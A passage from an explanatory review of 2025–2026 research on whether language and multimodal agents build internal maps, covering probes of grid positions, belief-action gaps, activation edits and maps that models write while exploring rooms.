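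Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, give a reason to take this possibility seriously. They studied the same model on a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door, interrupting its reasoning at different points and forcing it to choose a move. On average, the model settled on its final choice about halfway through its reasoning. At the last point tested, the forced choice matched the real one in all 1,276 decisions. The model has therefore effectively decided by the end of its reasoning, yet Arghal and colleagues' best decoder identified that decision correctly only two times in three. A decoder can miss information that the model is about to use, presumably because the model takes it from its own written reasoning and not from the three formatting tokens.

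The fall also appears with a different kind of probe, which Okcu and colleagues trained to pick the agent's position from the 39 cells it could occupy. Its exact accuracy fell from 34.8% before the model reasoned to 13.1% after, and the share of its answers within one step of the right cell fell from 95.5% to 60.8%.

### Wrong in the grid, right on the map

Suppose the goal is four cells straight above the agent in an open room, and the model moves right. In the real grid, this is a mistake. But if the goal is one column to the right in the decoded map, moving right is a step on a shortest path, and the model may have acted sensibly on a slightly wrong map.

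To look for such cases, Arghal and colleagues took the map decoded before the reasoning at each step, with the single most likely cell for the agent and for the goal. They then computed the best moves on that map. Their recovery rate is the share of mistakes that are correct on the decoded map:

recovery rate = (actions wrong in the real grid but right on the decoded map) / (all actions wrong in the real grid).

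The rate averaged 57.9% across the five grid sizes. Across wall densities, it ranged from 88.4% in nearly open grids to 37.4% in mazes. Open rooms have no rate because the model made no mistakes there. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The recovery rate covers only actions that were wrong in the real grid, so it leaves out correct actions that were wrong on the decoded map. On 15 × 15 grids, 78.7 of every 100 actions were right in the real grid and 21.3 were wrong. The recovery rate was 60.1%, so about 12.8 of the wrong actions were right on the decoded map. In total, 78.5 actions were right on the decoded map, so about 65.7 were right on both. That leaves about 13 correct actions that were wrong on the decoded map.

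| Per 100 actions, 15 × 15 | Right on decoded map | Wrong on decoded map | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in real grid | 65.7 | 13.0 | 78.7 |
| Wrong in real grid | 12.8 | 8.5 | 21.3 |
| Total | 78.5 | 21.5 | 100 |

About 13 mistakes fit the decoded map and about 13 correct actions do not, so the decoded map predicts the model's actions no better than the real grid does. At the other sizes it is worse. On 11 × 11 grids, for example, the same calculation gives about 12 mistakes that fit the decoded map and 19 correct actions that do not.

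The paper's appendix reports the reverse rate, the share of actions wrong on the decoded map that are right in the real grid. For 15 × 15 grids it is 61.1%, which agrees with the table (13.0 / 21.5 is about 60%). This is slightly higher than the share of real mistakes that are right on the decoded map. On 7 × 7 grids the difference is large, with a reverse rate of 86.6% against 48.3%. These rates give no reason to think that the model acts on the decoded map rather than on the grid in its prompt.

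Arghal and colleagues know the real grid exactly but can read the model's map only through an imperfect probe. Some of the 13 correct actions may fit the model's own map but not the decoded one because the probe misplaced the goal. If so, a better probe would raise the number of actions that fit. Some of the mistakes may also fit the decoded map only because of the probe's errors.

### What chance would produce

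The paper does not report a chance level for comparison with its recovery rates. Chance is fairly high because a grid often has more than one correct move. If the goal is above and to the right of the agent in an open room, both UP and RIGHT are correct. With the agent and the goal in random cells of an open 15 × 15 grid, any given move would be correct about 46% of the time. In a maze, usually only one of the four moves is correct, so the figure would be about 25%. The reported rates fall as grids get denser, and a lower chance level may explain part of that trend.

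The reported rates are mostly well above these levels, but a random map is too easy a comparison. The decoded map is an inexact copy of the real grid, and any inexact copy will make some wrong moves look right, particularly when the agent is nearly in line with the goal. A better baseline would be to move the agent and the goal in the real grid by random amounts as large as the probe's typical errors, then count how many mistakes fit the altered grid. The decoded map would explain something about the model only if it fit more of the mistakes than the altered grids did.

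An action can also match the decoded map because the probe missed a wall. The probe misses many inner walls, so the decoded map often shows a clear path straight to the goal. If the model's internal map includes a wall but the model heads straight for the goal anyway, it will seem to be acting on a map without the wall.

Okcu and colleagues examined three decisions in which the model walked into a wall. When they asked it, in separate runs, whether the cell in that direction was a wall, it answered correctly each time. In 15 other positions, it was always right about the four neighbouring cells, whereas probes on its activations before the reasoning were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction. So the model may still have information about a wall that is missing from a decoded map. However, the three failures were hand-picked, and a direct question may bring out information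 that the model did not use when it moved.

The model can also go wrong because it is drawn to an object it doesn't need. Arghal and colleagues placed a key in grids that had no door. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it closer to the key. These moves can be explained without any error in the map. The researchers suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

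Changes in the map also don't seem to explain why the model changes its mind during reasoning. Okcu and colleagues recorded 682 points at which the model's preferred move changed, and asked it each time about the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door. The correctness of at least one answer changed in only 14 cases. The model switched from a correct move to a wrong one in 161 cases, and in 66 of these all six answers stayed correct. The model could still have misplaced the goal, because the questions did not cover its position.

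In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B and two other models on games where the information that matters is hidden, such as another player's card or strategy. They estimated that the models would have earned a higher payoff in about 95% of games if they had played optimally on their decoded beliefs. They also trained a linear predictor directly on the information in the prompt. For some facts, it did little better than chance while the probe on the activations did well, so the model must have inferred those facts itself. This check would be uninformative in a fully visible grid, because the positions are already in the prompt.

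### Allowing for a blurred map

Choosing one cell for the agent and one for the goal discards the probe's uncertainty, so Arghal and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 3, 5 or 10 most likely cells for each. The share of actions that fit the decoded maps was then consistently higher than the share that fit the real grid. They take this as evidence that the model plans over a range of plausible positions.

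But extra candidates make a match easier whether or not the model does this. Three candidate cells for the agent and three for the goal give nine possible maps, and ten of each give 100. If an action passes when it is correct on any one of these maps, nearly every action may pass. For example, if one candidate goal is to the agent's upper right and another is to its lower left, each of the four moves is correct for one of them. One could check for this by counting how many of the moves the model did not choose would also have passed.

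Okcu and colleagues' measure, the belief-action gap, avoids this by weighting each possible state by its probability. They first use inverse reinforcement learning to infer from the model's moves how much it values each state. The gap is the expected value of the best single move minus the expected value of the move the model made.

Suppose the probe gives a 60% chance that the agent is in cell A and a 40% chance that it is in cell B. Going up is worth 1.0 from A and 0.2 from B, while going right is worth 0.6 from either. The expected values are 0.68 for up and 0.60 for right, so a model that goes right has a gap of 0.08.

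In states that the probes had not been trained on, the average gap fell from 0.316 before reasoning to 0.199 after. The decoded belief also became more spread out, as its entropy rose from 2.788 to 3.020. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with the decoded belief without making that belief more precise.

However, the vaguer belief alone could have reduced the gap. If the chances in the example change to 50% each, going up and going right are both worth 0.60, so the gap disappears even though the model has made the same move. The inferred values are also rough. On new states, they predicted 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing.

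### Editing the activations

To test whether the model uses its map, Arghal and colleagues paired 7 × 7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal and had no correct move in common. They copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other and checked whether its move changed. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, whether at the grid's own tokens, the formatting tokens before the reasoning or those after it. In the Sokoban agent, a much smaller network, editing one layer often changed the route.

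Copying all the layers at once did change the move, but according to the paper's main text, only at the grid's tokens or at the last token before the answer. (The appendix reports the result without that restriction.) Both results are unsurprising. Replacing every layer at the grid's tokens means the model processes the rest of the text with the same information as if the prompt had contained the other grid. The model computes its answer from the activations at the last token, so copying all of them also copies the answer. Neither result shows that the map decoded before the reasoning affects the move.

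The single-layer edits may have failed because they left other copies of the positions in place. Editing layer 15 at the grid's tokens, for example, leaves the original grid in layers 1 to 14. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the information is distributed across layers.

Okcu and colleagues had more success with the written reasoning. They combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. Depending on how much reasoning they transplanted, the model gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that went with the reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the move that went with the prompt. Adding one sentence in favour of the model's second choice changed the preferred move every time when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed it in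 9.6% of cases.

Their edits to activations were much weaker. Pushing the activations towards a chosen move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push of equal size. Replacing all the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens at one layer worked in at most 20.8% of cases.

The added sentences recommended a move, so the model's response to them shows that it follows its written reasoning, but not that it consults a map. Adding a sentence that gave a false position for the goal would test more directly whether the model consults a map. If the model then headed for the false position while the true one was still visible in the prompt, that would show that the written position determined the route.

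## Multimodal models that write down their own map

A probe requires access to a model's activations, which the companies behind the most capable models keep private. Researchers can still ask such a model to write out where things are, producing a reported map. Reading this map requires no probe, but the model composes it on request. In 2026, several groups collected reported maps from multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, while the models explored unfamiliar rooms.

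### A map at every step

*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) places models in buildings with three connected rooms, each measuring 6 × 6 cells and containing four objects. At the start, the model is told the number of rooms and the names of all 12 objects, but not where they are. It can turn, look at whatever lies within a 90-degree view, or go to an object in view, and it decides when to stop, within a limit of 20 steps. Its only task is to learn the layout, which the researchers then test with nine kinds of question, such as where the lamp is relative to the sofa, or what the model would see after a given series of moves.

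Every building comes in two versions with the same layout. In the text world, an observation is a phrase such as "chair is front-left and near". In the visual world, it is a rendered image, so the model also has to recognise the chair and judge its distance.

At each step, the researchers ask the model for two maps in JSON, a structured text format. The global map is allocentric and gives the position and facing direction of every object seen so far, relative to the starting point. The local map is egocentric and covers only the objects in the current view. In a separate test, the model receives an empty floor plan with marked points and must identify the ones it has not yet observed. The researchers compute six scores from these answers.

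| Score | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Final global map with the true layout |
| Perception | Local map with the true view, for objects seen for the first time |
| Consistency | Local map with the global map from the same step |
| Stability | Error of each object's entry with its error one step earlier |
| Self-tracking | The model's own position and heading, as implied by its global map, with the true ones |
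| Uncertainty | Points the model picks as unobserved with the truly unobserved ones |

The score for position is

(K / N) · exp(−RMSE / L),

where K is the number of objects on the map, N is the number in the building, RMSE is the typical position error, and L is the objects' typical distance from the origin. If a map shows 9 of 12 objects with a typical error of 2 cells, and L is 8 cells, the score is 0.75 × 0.78, or about 58%.

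### Errors of seeing and errors of keeping

Suppose the robot from the earlier examples sees the key three cells north of the crossing at step 5, but its final map has the key five cells north. Three different errors could produce that same final map, and the earlier maps help tell them apart. If the local map at step 5 shows the key five cells ahead, the robot misjudged the distance. If the local map is right and the global map from the same step is wrong, the robot made a mistake converting one into the other, perhaps because it had lost track of its own position. If both maps are right at step 5 and the global map is wrong at step 20, the entry changed while the key was out of sight.

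The table shows results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the best models in the study, which newer ones have since replaced.

| Score (%) | GPT-5.2, text | GPT-5.2, visual | Gemini, text | Gemini, visual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, overall | 80.0 | 32.2 | 81.4 | 52.1 |
| Correctness, position | 75.1 | 42.0 | 75.5 | 62.5 |
| Correctness, facing | 91.0 | 20.2 | 92.5 | 32.2 |
| Perception, position | 86.8 | 72.4 | 88.2 | 68.5 |
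| Perception, facing | 100 | 33.5 | 99.9 | 43.8 |
| Consistency, position | 86.0 | 58.7 | 84.8 | 68.3 |
| Stability, position | 67.6 | 56.4 | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| Self-tracking, position | 86.7 | 64.7 | 85.2 | 73.9 |
| Uncertainty | 64.5 | 53.7 | 79.2 | 70.2 |

In the visual world, the models mostly fail to perceive which way objects face. GPT-5.2 gets the facing direction right 33.5% of the time when an object first comes into view, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Its score on positions, by contrast, is 72.4% at first sight but falls to 42.0% on the final map. Zhang and colleagues conclude that later updates overwrite correct entries.

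Part of that drop has other causes. The position score falls when the map leaves objects out, and GPT-5.2 often goes through a newly found door before it finishes looking around the current room. A global map, unlike a local one, also requires the model to work out its own position.

The stability score is more direct evidence, but it is hard to interpret. An entry passes if it is at least as accurate as it was one step earlier. If a model forgot everything and estimated each position afresh at every step, with errors of the same typical size, its entries would pass about half the time, or somewhat more because ties count as passes. GPT-5.2 scored 56.4%, not far above that. But an error that grows by a fraction of a cell counts as much as losing the object, and an object that the model misplaced at first sight and never moved passes every time. Measuring how much each entry's error changes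 would be more informative than counting the changes.

The same models also answered the nine kinds of question better in the text world than in the visual one (72.0% against 46.0% for GPT-5.2, and 81.5% against 57.3% for Gemini). When a scripted explorer chose the route, GPT-5.2's score rose to 90.4% in the text world but only to 57.1% in the visual one, so poor exploration explains little of its difficulty with images. Three people scored 96.4% in the visual world.

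Liao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SpaMEM*, tried to separate perception from memory by changing the input. In simulated houses where objects appear, move and disappear, models wrote a structured record of the scene, given either a perfect text history of past states or images alone. They did much worse with images alone. However, with the text history, a model doesn't have to recognise objects and also has a lasting record of them, so losing either benefit could explain the drop.

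### Objects that move

After the first exploration, Zhang and colleagues moved or turned four objects and sent each model back to find the changes. In the text world, GPT-5.2 and Gemini both identified nearly all of them (F1 of about 98% or more). In the visual world, GPT-5.2 scored 68.0% for moved objects and 14.3% for turned ones, while Gemini scored 82.5% and 23.9%.

The researchers also measured whether the new map leaned towards the old one, which they call belief inertia. For a moved object, the measure is

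cos θ · exp(−d² / 2σ²).

θ is the angle between the remaining error and the direction back to the old entry, d is the distance between the old and new entries, and σ is the model's typical error for objects that stayed put. Suppose a chair moves from (0, 3) to (4, 3), and σ is 2. If the new entry is (1, 3), the error points back to the old place and the score is exp(−1/8), or 0.88. If the new entry is (5, 3), the error points the other way and the score is −0.04. Unbiased errors would average about zero. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.35 in the visual world and 0.13 in the text world, while Gemini averaged 0.14 in the visual world and 0.06 in the text world.

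For a turned object, inertia is the share of cases in which the model reports the same facing direction as before. In the visual world, it was 68.9% for GPT-5.2 and 51.1% for Gemini, compared with less than 8% for both in the text world. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a failure to overwrite old beliefs. But a model that cannot detect which way a chair faces may also give the same wrong answer twice, without any memory of the first. A good control would be to show a model only the second arrangement, because if it gave the same answers, the error would be in perception.

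### When the images leave the context

In *Theory of Space*, earlier observations stay in the model's context, the text and images it can draw on for its next output. In *Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), models move through photographs of 72 real indoor scenes for up to 40 steps, then answer questions about distances and directions, or reply that they cannot tell. But their context keeps only the starting photograph and the eight most recent ones, along with a text log of every move and the model's position.

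To measure the effect of the missing photographs, the researchers showed models the same random 40-step walk twice, once with every photograph and once with only the first and the last eight. GPT-6.1 Terra's score fell from 61.4% to 37.8%, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 70.1% to 61.7%.

They then gave a map test to GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5. At the end of each exploration, they asked the model whether it knew where each object in the questions was and, if so, to give the object's position relative to the start. The last column shows how many of the reported positions were in the correct quadrant, such as front-left. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

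| Model and object | Objects | Position given | Median error | Correct quadrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra, image in context | 736 | 91.4% | 0.42 m | 83.1% |
| Terra, image gone | 171 | 14.6% | 1.42 m | 52.0% |
| Terra, never seen | 82 | 18.3% | 1.93 m | 60.0% |
| Haiku, image in context | 633 | 90.8% | 0.50 m | 77.6% |
| Haiku, image gone | 36 | 47.2% | 2.06 m | 35.3% |
| Haiku, never seen | 320 | 29.7% | 2.39 m | 31.6% |

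Once the image was gone, Terra usually declined to give a position. It also declined 71.1% of the questions whose evidence had left the context and scored 89.3% on the rest. Liu and colleagues conclude that Terra has lost the positions of these objects rather than misremembered them. This matters in practice because a robot that declines to answer can go back and look instead of walking to a misremembered position.

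Terra's answers about objects it never saw support this conclusion. It gave positions for them slightly more often than for objects it had seen and lost, so having once seen an object made no visible difference. Still, how often a model declines also depends on its threshold for reporting uncertain estimates, so Terra might retain a rough direction without reporting it. If the researchers required a guess every time, any retained direction would lead to smaller errors for lost objects than for objects never seen.

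Most of the positions Haiku reported for lost objects may have been guesses rather than distorted memories. It gave positions for 17 of the 36 lost objects, and these were typically off by two metres, but its positions for objects it had never seen were nearly as good. The sample is too small to be sure.

Terra's reported map also looks less accurate than its answers. Only about half of the positions it gave for lost objects were in the correct quadrant, yet it did well on the questions it attempted after the evidence had left the context. Some of those questions may have involved a second object that was still in view, or the ones it attempted may have been easier.

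Opus lost less accuracy, scoring 83.2% on questions whose evidence had left the context, compared with 87.2% when the evidence was still there. Liu and colleagues did not give Opus the map test, so we don't know whether it could also report where the objects were.

### The format of the record

When old images are gone, a model depends on whatever record remains, and the format of that record affects its answers. Wei, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Thinking on Maps* (2025), using simplified street maps of blocks in 15 cities. The agent sees a window of 5 × 5 cells on a 20 × 20 map and travels until it has visited every point of interest, such as a shop or a station. It then answers four-option multiple-choice questions.

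The researchers compared four kinds of record. The first is the plain dialogue from the exploration. The second lists each place in the order visited, with everything visible there and the exact routes between places. The third is a graph of places and the roads that connect them. The fourth is a map with estimated positions and road shapes. The table shows the share of correct answers for GPT-5.2, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score in the last column.

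| Record | Direction | Distance | Shortest route | All questions | Gemini, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 53.3% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 43.9% | 79.4% |
| Sequence | 75.0% | 81.7% | 91.7% | 77.8% | 86.1% |
| Graph | 31.7% | 33.3% | 91.7% | 49.4% | 76.7% |
| Map | 42.5% | 45.0% | 93.3% | 59.2% | 72.2% |

The sequence gave the best overall score for all five models in the study. The graph was excellent for routes but left GPT-5.2 close to guessing on directions, which a list of connections does not record. When GPT-5.2 had the dialogue as well as the graph, its direction score returned to 53.3%, the same as with the dialogue alone, so the agent had observed directions that the graph did not preserve.

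The four records therefore differ in content as well as format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. The map's low distance scores are harder to explain, because accurate coordinates should make distances easy to work out. Either the stored positions were wrong or the models read them badly. Comparing the stored maps with the true ones would show which explanation is right.

A map can also help. In *Active Exploring like a Pigeon* (2026), a vision-language model answered more accurately when a top-down map replaced its plain-text history. The paper attributes the gain to the map's single frame of reference, whereas a text history mixes descriptions from different positions. That model had been trained for the task, unlike the general-purpose models that Wei and colleagues tested.

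The graph result is a reason for caution when using any reported map to read a model's memory. A model asked for coordinates may leave out things it could have reported in another form, such as that the key was visible from the crossing.

### Did the model use the map it wrote?

The main objection to reported maps is that they are outputs like any other. A model may write one from its context only when asked, after choosing all its moves without it. The map could then be accurate but have had no effect on what the model did. Unlike probing, asking for a map can also change the model's later behavior, because the map may stay in the context the model works from.

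The usual reply is that researchers can check a reported map, first against the world and then against what the model does next. Zhang et al. and Liu et al. both made the first check, with the results above. That check shows whether the map is right, but not whether the model relied on it.

For the second check, Zhang and colleagues compared how correct each model's maps were with how well it answered the questions. The correlations were 0.42 and 0.47 in the text world and 0.57 and 0.65 in the visual world. These are substantial, but a model that never entered one of the rooms will draw a poor map and answer badly even if it never consults the map. One of the nine kinds of question also asks for the objects' coordinates, which would produce some correlation by itself.

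They also gave the models the true map. Both then answered about 95% of questions correctly in both worlds, so they can use a map of this kind. When the models had to write their own map before answering, they did slightly worse than when they answered directly. Zhang and colleagues infer that a model's internal picture is richer than the map it writes. But the model may normally answer straight from the observations in its context and have no complete map.

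A correlation across buildings cannot show whether a particular mistake on the map leads to the matching mistake in an answer. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) compares maps and answers case by case, using single images rather than exploration. Each image shows a few simple solids on a flat floor, and the model judges statements about them, such as whether a cube would fit through the gap between two other objects. In a separate task, the model maps the scene from above by listing coordinates. Dan then used each map to work out whether each statement should be true.

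For Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, the maps and the answers agreed on 70% to 75% of statements, but much of that agreement could arise by chance. Opus's maps gave the right verdict about 70% of the time and its answers were right about 86% of the time, so the two would agree on roughly 64% of statements even if their errors were unrelated (0.70 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.14). For each model, the picture was misleading for 60 statements about fitting through gaps, and on these the correlation between map and answer ranged from −0.18 to +0.23. Dan suggests that the map and the answer may be separate outputs that both depend on the picture.

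When Dan gave each model its own map back as text, the model's answers matched the map on every item, including where the map was wrong. A written map can therefore determine an answer once it is in the context, but this does not show that the model used one before then.

A mismatch between a model's answer and its map may still be a useful reason to doubt the answer, even for a user who doesn't know the true layout. In *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), models drew layouts out of text characters, and their answers were much more accurate when they agreed with the drawing. The paper also found that models read such layouts well but have trouble constructing them, which is another reason a poor drawing need not mean a poor grasp of the scene.

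None of these tests involved changing an exploring agent's map and observing where it went. Zhang and colleagues requested a map at every step, so one could start by checking whether the agent's next move makes more sense on the reported map than in the real building. Arghal and colleagues made this comparison with decoded maps. A stronger test would be to put one false entry into the map.

### Reported maps beside decoded ones

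Dan also compared the two kinds of map directly in two small open-weight models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. A linear probe read each object's position from the activations at the image tokens covering that object. The models also drew the same scenes from above.

The drawn maps were badly squashed in depth. Dan measures this by dividing the objects' spread in depth by their spread in width and comparing the ratio with that of the true layout, so an undistorted map scores 1. The 4B model's drawn maps scored 0.25 and its decoded maps 1.01. Statements worked out from the decoded maps were right 80.2% of the time, compared with 31.5% for the drawn maps and 61.8% for the model's own answers. The drawn maps fall below 50% partly because the scoring counts near-ties as wrong. The model would seem to have almost no information about depth if it were judged by its drawings alone.

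The decoded maps, in turn, make the model look more capable than the evidence warrants. Dan trained the probe on true positions, so it would have learned to correct any consistent squashing, while the model drew its maps without any such training. The probe also read depth well from the activations that enter the language model's first layer (R² of 0.86, against 0.93 at the best layer). The same kind of probe, given only exact pixel measurements of the objects, got 87.8% of the statements right. The decoded map therefore shows that the information in the picture reached the language model, but not that the model had worked out a floor plan and then failed to draw it.

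Edits to the activations give a little evidence that the model uses this information to answer. Dan swapped the depths of two objects along the direction that encodes depth, at four times the natural size, and asked the model which object was closer. The swap reversed 6.7% to 8.8% of the answers, compared with 2.1% to 2.9% for random edits. But objects further away also appear higher in the picture, so the edit may have changed the model's record of height in the image rather than depth.

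Work on other models also finds that a written answer can omit information available inside the network. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), probes for spatial facts were most accurate in a language model's middle layers and much less accurate in the final ones. The final layers prepare the next word, so the drop may only mean that the model does not need the whole layout for each word it writes. *AnswerMap* (2026) uses neither drawing nor probes, and instead builds a map of locations in an image from the probabilities of a model's answers. For one medical model, Lingshu-7B, this map was 11 points better at locating things than the model's own pointing. For a model that was good at pointing, pointing gave more information than the map.
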